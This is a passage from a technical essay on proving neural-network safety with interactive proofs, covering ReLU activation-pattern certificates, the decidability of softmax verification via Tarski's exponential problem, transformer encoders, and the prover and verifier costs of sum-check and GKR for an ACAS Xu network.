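To see why, suppose some input $x$ is a violation. Running the network on $x$ produces some pattern $a$, and $x$ solves the linear program for $a$, so $U(a) = 1$. Conversely, suppose $U(a) = 1$. Then the linear program for $a$ has a solution, and its inequalities guarantee that the network, run on the input in that solution, computes the solution's other values, including the bad output. The argument uses no spacing or margin, so it is exact for the continuous region.

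The sum counts patterns, not inputs, so it gives the number of violating inputs only when it is 0. In the example $|x - \frac12|$, one input violates the property, but both units have a total of 0 there, so that input satisfies the conditions for all four patterns and the sum is 4. This double counting doesn't invalidate a safety proof, because it can't turn a positive count into zero.

If we declare every output bad, the sum counts all the patterns that can occur, which is close to counting the linear pieces of the network's function. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that counting these pieces is #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. They also show that counting them takes only polynomial memory under some common definitions of a piece, so interactive proofs exist for those counts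 as well.

### The gap in the first NP proof

The pattern argument comes from a repair to a well-known result. The 2017 paper that introduced the verification tool Reluplex claimed that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. To show that the problem is in NP, the paper argued that one can guess a violating input, run the network on it and check the output. But the input is a list of real numbers, and the paper gave no reason why some violating input should be short enough to write down.

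Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed this out and used the activation pattern as the certificate instead. The pattern has one bit per ReLU unit, and a verifier checks it by constructing and solving the linear program. They also note that the need to guess comes from the ReLU units, not the real-valued inputs. If the number of ReLU units is bounded, trying every pattern takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

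In the longer 2022 version, Sälzer and Lange extended the argument to every piecewise linear activation function with rational coefficients. The certificate then specifies one linear piece for each unit. Sälzer and Lange also supplied the bound missing in 2017. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. So if a network with rational weights has a violating input, it has one made of fractions of polynomial length.

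The bound comes from the corners of the set of solutions. In the table, the violating inputs with pattern 100 run from 0.4995 to 0.5, so the corners are the fractions 999/2000 and 1/2. In general, a corner is a point where enough of the inequalities hold with equality to determine it. Cramer's rule then gives each coordinate as a quotient of two determinants. An $m \times m$ determinant with $b$-bit entries has at most about $m(b + \log_2 m)$ bits, which is polynomial in the length of the program.

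Logicians proved similar results long before neural network verification began. Ferrante and Rackoff showed in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition* (1975) that a statement about real numbers using only addition and comparison keeps its truth value if its variables range over a suitable finite set of fractions instead of all real numbers. Sontag's *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) settled how hard such statements are to decide, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* identifies the activation-pattern argument as the simplest case of his theorem.

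### From patterns or fractions to a sum

Sälzer and Lange were interested in NP, and neither of their papers mentions sums or interactive proofs. They do not state the following step, but it takes only a short derivation from their results.

The pattern argument leads to the sum of $U(a)$ over all patterns. Since $U$ has a polynomial-time algorithm, a Boolean circuit of polynomial size can compute it, and the encoding with one extra variable per gate turns this circuit into a polynomial suitable for sum-check. The circuit has to solve a linear program, so it will be large. A condition with several alternatives, such as "one of the nine other labels scores at least as high", needs one linear program per alternative.

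Their size bound limits the length of the shortest violating input, so we can instead sum $V$ over all inputs made of fractions up to that length. The circuit then only has to run the network in exact fraction arithmetic, not solve a linear program. Suppose we allow numerators from 0 to 15 and denominators from 1 to 15 for the network $f$. The only fraction within 0.0005 of 1/2 is 1/2 itself, which occurs as 1/2, 2/4 and so on up to 7/14, so the sum is 7. These 240 pairs are fewer than the 256 points of the 8-bit grid, but they include the peak.

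The disadvantage of using fractions is their length. For example, suppose an ACAS Xu network has five real inputs, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and whole-number weights and biases between −128 and 127. For any fixed pattern, each unit's total is a linear function of the five inputs with coefficients below $2^{83}$. If the numbers that describe the region are no longer than these coefficients, a corner can be written as five numerators over a common denominator, each at most about 430 bits long. The corner then takes up to about 2,600 bits, compared with 300 for a pattern.

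Both derivations need fixed weights. If the weights can vary, for instance because radiation may flip bits in memory, a unit multiplies one unknown by another and the program is no longer linear. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that finding a violation then becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even for networks without ReLU units and even if each weight can vary only within a very narrow range.

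Continuous inputs are therefore no obstacle in principle for ReLU networks with fixed rational weights, and the same holds for other piecewise linear functions. A sum over a grid has one variable for each input bit, while a sum over patterns has one for each ReLU unit, not counting the gate variables in either case. Which sum is longer depends on the network. An ACAS Xu network has 160 input bits on a grid with 32 bits per input, but 300 pattern bits, so the sum over patterns is longer. The digit classifier of Henzinger and colleagues takes 4,704 input bits, but a real-valued ReLU network of the same shape has at most 106 pattern bits, so the sum over patterns is shorter.

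Intervals like those of Henzinger and colleagues can shorten this sum too. If the interval for a unit's total doesn't contain 0, the unit's bit is fixed, so it is no longer a variable. *PREMAP* uses the same distinction and splits the region only on the units that can change state. Twenty such units would give about a million linear programs, which a verifier could solve without help, but 106 would give about $8 \times 10^{31}$.

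## Can softmax networks over the real numbers be encoded exactly?

Fixing the activation pattern turns a ReLU network into a linear function because each unit has only two linear pieces. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, the method requires every activation function to consist of finitely many linear pieces and every varying quantity to enter linearly. Softmax fails the first condition because the exponential function is curved everywhere. We could approximate the exponential with short linear pieces, but the resulting sum would describe a slightly different network.

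Summing over fractions fails too. Applied to the pair of scores $(z, 0)$, softmax gives the first one the probability

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{e^z}{e^z + 1}.$$

This function is called the sigmoid and is also a common activation function. Suppose an output of exactly 2/3 is a violation. The only input that produces it is $z = \ln 2$, where $e^z = 2$, and this input is irrational. An unsafe ReLU network with rational weights always has a violating input made of fractions of limited length, but here no fraction is a violating input.

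### Tarski's question

In 1951 Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether an algorithm could still do this if the statements also included the exponential function, and the question is still open.

The question doesn't arise for ReLU networks, because statements about them need only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives an algorithm even for statements that alternate "for all" and "there exists". For smooth activation functions, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verification is exactly as hard as Tarski's problem. The theorem covers networks that may use ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU,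 which is $\ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1)$.

Reducing network verification to Tarski's problem is the easy direction, and *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) had already used it. A sigmoid unit with input $x$ and output $y$ satisfies $(e^x + 1)\,y = e^x$, so a statement about the network becomes a statement about real numbers with exponentials. The same works for softmax with any number of scores, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify softmax networks.

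In the other direction, a verification tool has to answer arbitrary questions about exponentials. The obstacle is multiplication, because a network only multiplies its values by fixed weights and never by each other. Isac and colleagues get round this with logarithms. A property can require that a unit's output be $x$ and then refer to the unit's input, which runs the activation function backwards. For $x$ between 0 and 1, they combine three functions:

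$$\sigma^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \mathrm{NLReLU}(x) = \ln x.$$

Logarithms can express products, since $\ln a + \ln b = \ln ab$. Products can then be used to build the function $\exp(1/(1+x^2))$. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that deciding statements that contain this function is enough to answer Tarski's question.

This proof needs NLReLU, which few networks use, so it doesn't establish that networks with only ReLU and softmax are hard to verify. Isac and colleagues left removing NLReLU to future work. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) needs only the sigmoid and identity functions, but its result is about training, where the weights are also unknown and multiplying a weight by a value already gives a product of two unknowns.

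### Multiplying with sigmoids alone

A short calculation, which neither paper contains, removes NLReLU from the verification proof. Take $x$ between 0 and 1, and choose $a$ and $b$ so that $\sigma(a) = x$ and $\sigma(b) = (1+x)/2$. Then $a - b = \ln\frac{x}{1+x}$, and a third sigmoid gives

$$\sigma(a-b) = \frac{x}{1+2x} = \frac12\Big(1 - \frac{1}{1+2x}\Big).$$

Linear conditions on sigmoids therefore give the reciprocal of $1 + 2x$, which can be any number between 1 and 3. Reciprocals in turn give squares. For $t$ between 1 and 2,

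$$\frac1t - \frac1{t+1} = \frac{1}{t^2+t},$$

and six times this number again lies between 1 and 3, so we can take its reciprocal and recover $t^2 + t$. With $t = 1.5$, the difference is 0.2667, six times that is 1.6, the reciprocal is 0.625, and multiplying by 6 gives 3.75, which is indeed $2.25 + 1.5$. Squares give products, because $2pq = (p+q)^2 - p^2 - q^2$. Shifting and scaling extends this to all numbers between −1 and 1, and we can write a larger number as a fraction whose numerator and denominator lie in that range.

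Once we have products, we can encode $e^z$ as the number that gives $\sigma(z)$ when multiplied by $1 - \sigma(z)$, and the rest of the proof by Isac and colleagues still works. ReLU units can carry values unchanged from layer to layer, since $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. So verifying networks with ReLU and softmax over the real numbers is equivalent to Tarski's problem.

### What an exact encoding would settle

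Suppose someone offers a general exact encoding, meaning a method that turns any ReLU and softmax network over the real numbers, with any linear safety property, into an interactive proof system for the claim that the network is safe. The following premises then apply.

1. A problem that has interactive proofs with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier lies in PSPACE.
2. Every problem in PSPACE has an algorithm that always stops with the right answer.
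3. An algorithm that decides the safety of every such network would answer Tarski's question.

The encoding would therefore imply that the answer to Tarski's question is yes. If the encoding is a finite sum over a finite field, the first premise isn't needed, because a computer could add up all the terms. The conclusion therefore holds even for encodings far too long for any verifier to use.

The argument doesn't prove such an encoding is impossible, because the answer to Tarski's question may be yes. But a yes would not be enough for an interactive proof, since an algorithm may need far more memory than PSPACE allows.

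Multiplication alone doesn't cause this difficulty. Hankala and colleagues note that deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution is in PSPACE. So networks with squaring units have exact interactive proofs even over the real numbers.

The argument also doesn't rule out exact encodings of special classes of networks. Ivanov and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer if each input has its own interval and the property concerns only the outputs. They replace each input $y$ by $Y = e^y$. For example, $\sigma(2y - 1)$ becomes $Y^2/(Y^2 + e)$, and only polynomials are left. With two hidden layers, the exponent in the second layer contains the output of a sigmoid, so the substitution no longer removes the exponential.

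However, their theorem requires $e^b$ to be rational for every bias $b$, and $e^b$ is irrational for every rational $b$ except 0. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti, 2025) covers this case. It gives an algorithm for polynomial systems that may also contain a constant such as $e^{1/10}$ and its integer powers. If all weights, biases and interval ends are rational, every constant in the one-layer problem is a power of a single number of this kind. But the known bound on the algorithm's running time is triply exponential, which is far too weak to put the problem in PSPACE.

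### Outputs exactly on the boundary

Verifying softmax networks could be undecidable even though a computer can calculate their outputs to as many digits as we like, because those digits may not settle whether an output exactly equals a threshold. Suppose the input region is closed and bounded, and an output of 1/2 or more is a violation. If the largest output is 0.4999, a fine enough search will establish that the network is safe, and if it is 0.5001, the search will find a violation. If it is exactly 1/2, the network is unsafe, but we can't rule out that the largest output is slightly below 1/2, however many digits we calculate.

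Such ties lead to hard questions about numbers. For example, nobody has proved that $e^e$ is irrational. If it equaled a fraction, a computer comparing the two could calculate digits forever without finding a difference. *Undecidable problems* (2012) likewise traces the difficulty of adding exponentials to open questions in transcendental number theory.

A known gap around zero would solve the problem. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti explain how to test a quantity known to be either 0 or larger than $1/t$ in absolute value. We compute it with an error below $1/(2t)$. If the result is at most $1/(2t)$ in absolute value, the quantity is 0. Otherwise, the quantity has the same sign as the result. For the systems of exponential equations in Tarski's problem, a suitable $t$ always exists, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one.

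Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns $n$ real numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others. It claims that among these numbers and their exponentials, at least $n$ are not related by any polynomial equation with integer coefficients. Applied to 1 and $e$, it implies that $e^e$ is irrational. Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that a yes answer is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so a general exact encoding of softmax networks would imply that the weaker form is true.

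Work published since 2023 has not removed the need for the conjecture. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) shows that, if the conjecture holds, every true statement about the real numbers with exponentials follows from a simple list of axioms. This gives a new algorithm for deciding whether a statement is true, which searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of the statement or of its negation. Without the conjecture, the paper proves only a partial result about the exponential function restricted to numbers between −1 and 1. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti also describe Tarski's problem as solved only conditionally, and they list neural network verification among the fields that rely on the conditional answer.

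### Inputs of any length

The inputs so far have had a fixed number of coordinates, but a transformer reads texts of different lengths. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a transformer encoder, which reads a whole text and returns one verdict, accepts at least one text. If accepting a text is the violation, this is the same as asking whether the encoder is unsafe.

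For a class of encoders that use hardmax in place of softmax, no algorithm can decide in general whether an encoder accepts at least one text. Hardmax gives all the attention to the highest-scoring positions. The proof uses tiling puzzles, in which only certain tiles may be neighbours. A text lists the tiles of a triangle row by row. The encoder uses attention to look up each tile's neighbours, and it accepts the text exactly when every pair of neighbours fits and the first and last tiles are the required ones. An accepted text therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution of some size, and no algorithm can decide that for every puzzle.

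Any single length can be checked, because there are only finitely many texts of that length. But there are infinitely many lengths, and there is no general way to tell when to stop checking. The problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. *Iterated Narrow Networks* finds that, even without attention, it is undecidable whether a ReLU network four units wide that repeatedly processes its own output ever reaches a bad state. The question becomes NP-complete if the number of steps has a limit written in unary, as a row of that many marks.

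Keeping the number of bits fixed makes the problem decidable. Sälzer and colleagues show that if an encoder with fixed-width arithmetic and periodically repeating position signals accepts a very long text, one can cut out part of the text without changing the verdict. So if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. This holds for both softmax and hardmax. If the position signals can be arbitrary, the problem is still decidable but at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. The hardness proof uses hardmax, and the paper leaves open whether softmax encoders are equally hard.

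Where the question of whether an encoder accepts some text is in NEXPTIME, several provers who can't communicate with each other could prove that it does. Nobody knows whether they could always prove that it accepts no text, and the same is true for floating-point networks that allow any exponent.

If inputs have a length limit that counts towards the size of the problem, deciding whether a violation exists is again in NP, and deciding safety is in coNP. This is usual in practice, since language models have a maximum input length. With 131,072 possible tokens and a limit of 16,384 tokens, each token takes 17 bits and a full-length input takes 278,528 bits. If the arithmetic also uses a fixed number of bits, a Boolean circuit of manageable size computes the violation indicator, and the encoding with one variable per gate applies.

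The fixed width is still necessary here. Sälzer and colleagues assume that one can compute exactly, in polynomial time, whether an encoder accepts a text. With softmax over the real numbers, even the answer for a single text may depend on whether some expression in exponentials equals 1.

### Allowing a tolerance

Ties stop mattering if we give up certainty about near misses. *Iterated Narrow Networks* defines verification with a tolerance δ. The answer must be "unsafe" if some output comes within δ of a bad output, and "safe" if every output stays more than 2δ away, but it can be either in between. Under this definition, finding a violation is NP-complete for the sigmoid, tanh and other common smooth functions. Ivanov and colleagues had already pointed out that verification of sigmoid networks becomes decidable once all conditions are relaxed by a small δ.

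The argument for membership in NP also applies to networks with softmax layers between ordinary ones, although the theorem in *Iterated Narrow Networks* doesn't cover softmax or attention. A computer can calculate softmax quickly to any precision, and softmax never increases the distance between two lists of scores. We can therefore choose a grid and a precision fine enough that rounding the input and the arithmetic changes the output by at most δ/4 in total. As in the stricter grid count for ReLU networks, we then count every grid point whose calculated output lies within 1.5δ of a bad output.

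If the count is 0, every real input in the region has an output more than δ away from every bad output. Conversely, if all outputs are more than 2δ away, the count is 0. Sum-check can therefore prove that the real-valued softmax network is safe in the region, as long as the safety margin is more than 2δ.

This requires moderate precision. *Iterated Narrow Networks* allows an error of $\delta/(4TL^T)$ per step when there are $T$ steps and each enlarges errors by at most a factor of $L$. For six layers with $L = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 32 binary places, and halving $\delta$ adds one more. A network that is safe by less than $\delta$ may fail the test, and no choice of $\delta$ works for every safe network.

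The alternative is to define the network with the quantized softmax, as Solberg does. At a fixed input length, the sum over gate variables is then exact and needs no margin, but a claim about the original real-valued softmax would need a separate bound on the difference between the two.

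## What do the verifier and the prover have to pay?

Proving that the sum is 0 takes the prover and the verifier very different amounts of work. An ACAS Xu network, for example, has 5 inputs, six layers of 50 units and 5 outputs, so it has 250 + 5 · 2,500 + 250 = 13,000 weights. If we use 8-bit numbers and count gates as we did for the digit classifier, each multiplication and the addition that follows it take about 460 gates. The circuit for $V$ then has about 6 million gates, or at most 18 million with wire copies.

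### The verifier's share

Sum-check takes one round per variable, so the encoding with gate variables needs $n+s$ rounds. In each round the prover sends four field elements, because the degree is at most 3, and the verifier does only a few operations. At the end, the verifier evaluates $g$ once, which takes a few multiplications per gate. In *Simple Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems for Locally-Characterizable Sets*, Goldreich and Rothblum (2018) note that this last evaluation dominates the verifier's work in sum-check. But this encoding has about as many rounds as gates, so the rounds take roughly as much work as the evaluation.

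For the ACAS Xu network, 18 million rounds of 64 bytes each add up to about 1.2 gigabytes of messages. The arithmetic takes seconds on an ordinary computer, but exchanging the messages takes about four days over a connection with a 20-millisecond delay. This is slow but feasible, and the time hardly depends on how many inputs the region contains.

### Why the order of the variables matters

Goldreich and Rothblum's prover computes its message in round $i$ from $(d+1) \cdot 2^{m-i}$ values of the polynomial, where $m$ is the number of variables. This is infeasible when $m$ is 18 million. But almost all terms of our sum are 0, because each input has only one valid trace. The prover can skip those terms, but only if the parties fix the variables in a suitable order.

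Suppose the verifier and prover fix the variables in the order $w_s, w_{s-1}, \dots, w_1$, followed by the input bits. When they reach $w_k$, the later gate variables already hold random field elements, but the inputs and $w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}$ still range over bits. Gates 1 to $k-1$ therefore read only bits, so for each input $x$, every setting of $w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}$ contributes 0 except the one that matches the first $k-1$ gate values in the trace. The prover adds at most $2^n$ terms in each round.

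The opposite order destroys this structure. If the verifier has fixed an AND gate's two inputs at 5 and 7, the gate's check polynomial is $1 - 35 = -34$ when the gate's variable is 0 and 35 when it is 1. One of these values would be 0 if the inputs were bits, but here neither is, so the prover can't discard either case. Every gate that reads a fixed wire can double the number of nonzero terms. In the first layer of the ACAS Xu network, 16,000 AND gates read an input bit, so fixing the inputs and their copies first can leave up to $2^{16,000}$ nonzero terms. If every gate read a fixed wire, there could be $2^s$.

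The zero-check seems to fall into this trap, because it replaces the inputs with a random point $z$ at the very start. It escapes because $g$ has degree 1 in each input bit, which means that

$$g(z, w) = \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} \chi_x(z)\, g(x, w).$$

The prover can therefore still go through the $2^n$ bit strings, one trace for each, and multiply each result by its weight.

In the good order, the prover keeps one running product per input and in each round changes only the few factors that contain the new variable. This takes about $2^n \cdot s$ multiplications over all rounds. But the prover needs the traces in every round. For the ACAS Xu network at 8 bits per input, storing them would take about 800,000 terabytes, because there are $2^{40}$ traces of 6 million bits each. If the prover reruns the network in each round instead, it multiplies its work by the number of rounds.

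### Checking a circuit layer by layer

The GKR protocol (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) needs far fewer rounds. It reduces a claim about a circuit's output to a claim about the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) explains the protocol for circuits made of NAND gates, which output $1 - ab$ on input bits $a$ and $b$.

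Number the layers from 0 at the output to $d$ at the input, and give each gate in a layer a name made of bits. Let $\alpha_i(u)$ be the value of gate $u$ in layer $i$. Let $\varphi_i(q, u, v)$ be 1 if gate $q$ in layer $i-1$ reads gates $u$ and $v$ in layer $i$, and 0 otherwise. With a tilde for the multilinear extension,

$$\tilde\alpha_{i-1}(q) = \sum_{u,v} \tilde\varphi_i(q,u,v)\,\big(1 - \tilde\alpha_i(u)\,\tilde\alpha_i(v)\big)$$

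for every point $q$ of the field. If $q$ is the name of a gate, only one pair $(u,v)$ contributes, and the equation just says what that gate computes.

The sum runs over pairs of gate names, not over the gates' possible values. A layer of a million gates has 20-bit names, so sum-check needs only 40 rounds for it. At the end, the verifier needs the values of $\tilde\alpha_i$ at two random points $u$ and $v$. It can't compute these values itself, so the prover supplies them and the verifier checks that they are consistent with the prover's last message.

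One claim about layer $i-1$ has now become two claims about layer $i$, and after 500 layers there would be $2^{500}$. To prevent this, the parties draw a line through the two points, $\ell(t) = (1-t)u + tv$. The prover sends the polynomial $h(t)$ that gives the values of $\tilde\alpha_i$ along the line. The verifier checks that $h(0)$ and $h(1)$ are the two stated values, draws a random $t$ and continues with the single claim that $\tilde\alpha_i(\ell(t)) = h(t)$. If either stated value was false, an $h$ that passes this check is the wrong polynomial, so it is wrong at almost every $t$. In the last layer, the verifier knows the input and evaluates its extension without help.

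For an input of $n$ bits and a circuit of size $S$ and depth $d$, Jin gives the prover's time as polynomial in $S$ and the verifier's as $n$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $\log S$. The wiring has to be regular enough for the verifier to evaluate $\tilde\varphi_i$ without listing all the gates. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) presents GKR as the remedy for plain sum-check, whose honest prover needs more than polynomial time for general computations. For a safety proof, prover time polynomial in $S$ does not guarantee a practical running time, because the circuit itself has to cover every input.

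### One circuit for all inputs

To prove safety with GKR, we take $2^n$ copies of the circuit for $V$, one for each input, and add their outputs in pairs, which takes $n$ layers. If one copy has depth $D$ and $s$ gates, the whole circuit has depth $n + D$ and about $2^n \cdot s$ gates. Its output is the number of violations modulo $p$.

All copies have the same wiring, and a gate reads only from its own copy. We can therefore name a gate by the input $x$ of its copy and its name $u$ within the copy. Inside the copies, the equation for a layer becomes

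$$\tilde\alpha_{i-1}(c, q) = \sum_{x,u,v} \chi_x(c)\,\tilde\varphi_i(q,u,v)\,\big(1 - \tilde\alpha_i(x,u)\,\tilde\alpha_i(x,v)\big),$$

where $\varphi_i$ describes the wiring of a single copy. Each layer takes at most about $n + 2\log_2 s$ rounds.

The verifier's work at the input layer is also small, although the circuit has $2^n$ sets of inputs, one per copy. In copy $x$, input bit $j$ is $x_j$, and the extension of this pattern is a sum of $n$ terms. The weights are the same in every copy, so the verifier reads each of them once. If the wiring has no short formula, the verifier goes through the gates of a single copy once.

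A zero-check doesn't require the adding layers. The copies output the values $V(x)$, and $W$ is the multilinear extension of those values. The parties can therefore begin with the claim that $W(z) = 0$ at a random point $z$, which has the form GKR starts from.

Suppose the ACAS Xu circuit is 500 gates deep, which is plausible with fast adders. At 8 bits per input, counting the violations takes about (40 + 500) · (40 + 46) ≈ 46,000 rounds and 3 megabytes of messages, instead of 18 million rounds and 1.2 gigabytes.

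The prover gains much less. It has to evaluate all the copies and then do a similar amount of work to compute its messages. If the parties fix the bits of $x$ first in each layer, the number of copies the prover goes through halves each round, so these rounds together take only about twice as much work as the first. The total stays near $2^n \cdot s$, as with the sum over gate variables.

### Committing to every trace

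The prover can reduce the factor $s$ by committing to the trace of every input in the region, using one field element per value instead of one bit per gate. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the whole table of traces, and the two then check the table with sum-check, lookup arguments and a zero-check. This reduces the prover's work per input from 6 million gates to about 13,000 multiplications and a few hundred lookups.

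The fingerprint usually comes from a Merkle tree, which is built with a hash function. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string. The prover hashes the entries of the table, then pairs of the results, and so on until one string is left. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) calls a hash function collision-resistant if it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs always exist, because there are more possible tables than short strings. A prover that found one could commit to a table and change an entry after seeing the challenges.

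Proofs of this kind are called arguments, and short ones are called succinct arguments. As Goldreich and Rothblum point out, arguments are sound only against computationally feasible cheating, while sum-check and GKR are sound against every prover. The weaker guarantee is enough for most purposes, but for very large regions the verifier would have to require a longer hash. Finding a collision for a 256-bit hash takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, so a prover powerful enough to go through a region of $2^{128}$ inputs honestly could also cheat.

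### What the numbers come to

Jia and Rinard's runs give a realistic speed for plain enumeration, about a million inputs per second on a network with over four times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network. At that speed, trying every input takes:

| Region | Inputs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 8 bits per input | $2^{40} \approx 10^{12}$ | 13 days |
| ACAS Xu, 10 bits per input | $2^{50} \approx 10^{15}$ | 36 years |
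| ACAS Xu, 12 bits per input | $2^{60} \approx 10^{18}$ | 37,000 years |
| ACAS Xu, 16 bits per input | $2^{80} \approx 10^{24}$ | 39 billion years |
| 28 × 28 image, each pixel may move one grey level | $3^{784} \approx 10^{374}$ | over $10^{360}$ years |

At 8 bits, a fast computer can check the property in two weeks without a proof. Proving it takes longer. The GKR prover has to process $2^{40}$ copies of 6 million gates, which would take 21 years at 10 billion multiplications per second, even with only one multiplication per gate. Committed traces would take less time. If proving all the runs took 50 times as long as computing them, as in Solberg's system for language models, one machine would need about two years, or a hundred machines a week. The overhead may be different for such a small network. But a one-off computation of this size could be worthwhile if it convinced many weak verifiers,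 provided each of them could send its own challenges.

At 16 bits, a million machines would need 39,000 years just to try all the inputs, without proving anything. For the image, the figure of $10^{374}$ is slightly too high, because a pixel that is already black or white can change in only one direction. But even if every pixel had only two possible values, there would be $10^{236}$ inputs. A prover that can handle $2^{40}$ inputs could cover changes to 25 of the 784 pixels.

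The verifier's work would be almost the same. Two bits can describe each pixel's change, so the image region has 1,568 input bits. For the digit classifier, which has 16 million gates and a depth of 500, GKR would take about 800,000 rounds and 50 megabytes of messages. Interaction makes the result easy to check, but counting the violations remains as hard as before.

### Can the prover do better?

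A prover that is fast for every network is unlikely to exist. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that if the honest prover for any coNP-complete problem ran in polynomial time, all NP problems would have fast randomized algorithms. A computer could play both prover and verifier and see whether the verifier accepts. Most complexity theorists believe that some NP problems have no such algorithm.

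This describes the worst case, but the provers in the classic protocols take exponential time even in the best case, because they go through the whole truth table however simple the formula is. Couillard and colleagues think this is why nobody uses these protocols in practice. The protocols were designed to show which problems have interactive proofs, and the prover's time doesn't matter for that.

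Reducing the interaction doesn't help the prover either. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) shows how to prove a count with a single message. The method splits the $n$ input bits into two halves and adds up the polynomial over the second half. This leaves a polynomial in the first half, whose $2^{n/2}$ values must still be added. A single-variable polynomial $R(t)$ can take all these values at $2^{n/2}$ agreed points, and the prover sends its coefficients. The verifier computes $R$ at one random point itself and compares the result with the prover's polynomial. If they match, it evaluates the prover's polynomial at the agreed points and adds up the $2^{n/2}$ values.

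Both the length of the message and the verifier's time are about $2^{n/2}$. With $c > 2$ rounds, they fall to about $2^{n/(c+1)}$. These bounds refuted a conjecture by Russell Impagliazzo and others that no proof system with a fixed number of rounds could do much better than trying all $2^n$ assignments. The paper doesn't state the prover's time for counting, but we can estimate it. If the original polynomial has total degree $d$, then $R$ has degree up to $d \cdot 2^{n/2}$, so the prover needs about that many of its values. Each value is a sum of $2^{n/2}$ terms, so computing them directly takes at least $d \cdot 2^n$ evaluations.

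Williams's method also needs a low degree, and the theorem for circuits requires the depth to be small compared with $n$. With 16 bits per input, the ACAS Xu circuit has 80 input bits and a depth of several hundred, so the bound on its degree is far larger than the number of inputs. Gate variables would lower the degree, but they would raise the number of variables from 80 to millions, and the exponent is half the number of variables.

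### Provers that follow a solver

A prover can avoid the truth table by working from a more compact description of $V$. Couillard and colleagues use binary decision diagrams, which test one input bit at a time, branch on the result, and merge branches that continue in the same way. To decide whether 1,000 bits contain an odd number of ones, a diagram needs at most two nodes per bit, one for an odd count so far and one for an even count. That makes about 2,000 nodes, while the truth table has $2^{1000}$ rows.

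A diagram can also be read as a polynomial. If a node tests $x$ and its two branches have the values $u$ and $v$, the node has the value $(1-x)u + xv$, which is defined for any field element $x$. The whole diagram then gives the multilinear extension of its function, which the prover can evaluate at a random point in one pass. For a safe network, the final diagram is a single node with the value 0, so the prover's work is mainly in building the diagrams for the intermediate gates. Couillard and colleagues prove that responding to the verifier takes at most about $n$ times as long as building the diagrams, and a caching method in their program removes the factor $n$.

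The program, called blic, solved 96 of 172 logic puzzles with "for all" and "there exists" within ten minutes each, while three established solvers managed between 87 and 98. Producing the proof took about 2.8 times as long as solving the puzzle. On the largest instances of a domino game, blic took 25 seconds and exchanged about 132 megabytes with the verifier, which took one second. A rival program that writes ordinary proofs took 80 minutes and wrote 7.5 gigabytes, and checking the proofs took about 90 more minutes. Part of that gap arises because the rival program and its checker are written in Python.

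None of these puzzles was a neural network, and networks may not have small diagrams. For the sign of a single unit's total, a diagram only has to store the running total as the inputs are added. But the second layer depends on all 50 units of the first, so a diagram for one of its units may have to store 50 running totals at once. Couillard and colleagues also left out a set of benchmarks with many variables, because diagram-based solvers do badly on them without further optimization.

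Other provers start from the output of a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment that makes a logical formula true. Here the formula is "the circuit for $V$ outputs 1", and the network is safe exactly when no assignment satisfies it. Solvers can prove that none does by resolution, which combines "$x$ or $A$" and "not $x$ or $B$" into "$A$ or $B$". If repeated steps lead to a contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable. Such a proof can be far shorter than the truth table, but it can run to hundreds of terabytes, and for some formulas every resolution proof is exponentially long.

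The 2024 protocol of Czerner, Esparza and colleagues lets a prover convince a verifier that such a proof exists without sending it. It works for a version of the Davis–Putnam procedure, a method from 1960 that removes variables one at a time. The protocol increases the prover's work by at most a polynomial factor, which was nearly constant in experiments. However, the prover has to use Davis–Putnam, which is several orders of magnitude slower than modern solvers.

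In 2026, Czerner and colleagues extended the idea to arbitrary resolution proofs, using two provers that may not communicate. The verifier's time grows linearly with the size of the formula, and the provers' time is at most about $n$ times the length of the resolution proof. In tests, the provers took about 150 times as long as the solver picosat. Because the verifier has to assume that the provers do not communicate, they recommend such protocols for guarding against errors, not deliberate cheating. The largest formulas in the tests had 250 variables, while the ACAS Xu circuit at 8 bits would give a formula with about 6 million.

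## What does a finite-field proof say about the network that actually runs?

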